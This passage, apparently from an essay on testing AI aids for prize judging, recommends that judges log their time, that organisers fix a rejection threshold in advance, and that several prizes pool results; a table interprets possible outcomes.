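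Judges should log how long they spend reading the entry, reading critiques, checking claims and discussing. Organisers shouldn't set a time limit, because it would hide any time the aid saves or adds. Organisers should also record their own hours. Purdue's four hours, for example, don't include the time staff spent writing the scoring rules and adjusting the model's instructions until its scores matched theirs.

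The organisers should decide before the contest how much worse the aided panel would have to do for them to reject the aid. They might, for instance, reject it if the aided panel misses more of the planted good entries than the unaided panel does, by more than five percentage points. Otherwise they may be tempted to excuse a drop in standards once they see how much time the aid saved.

| What the aided panel does, compared with the unaided one | What the result would suggest |
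|---|---|
| Takes less time, separates flawed from corrected versions at least as well, and loses no more good entries | The panel can assess more entries at the same standard |
| Separates flawed from corrected versions better but takes as long or longer | The aid improves judgment but doesn't let the panel assess more entries |
| Takes less time but loses more good entries | The panel can assess more entries only at a lower standard |
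| Marks down flawed and corrected versions alike | The aid makes judges harsher without helping them tell entries apart |
| Agrees more often but separates the versions no better | Judges may be following the same AI |

A single contest could probably detect only large effects. If each panel gets 77 entries and about 40% survive the first pass, chance alone could produce a 15-percentage-point difference between the panels' survival rates, which is larger than the 9-point effect Lane and colleagues found with 228 screeners. To detect a 9-point effect, or to show that an aid stays within a five-point limit, the organizers of several prizes would need to use the same procedure and combine their results.
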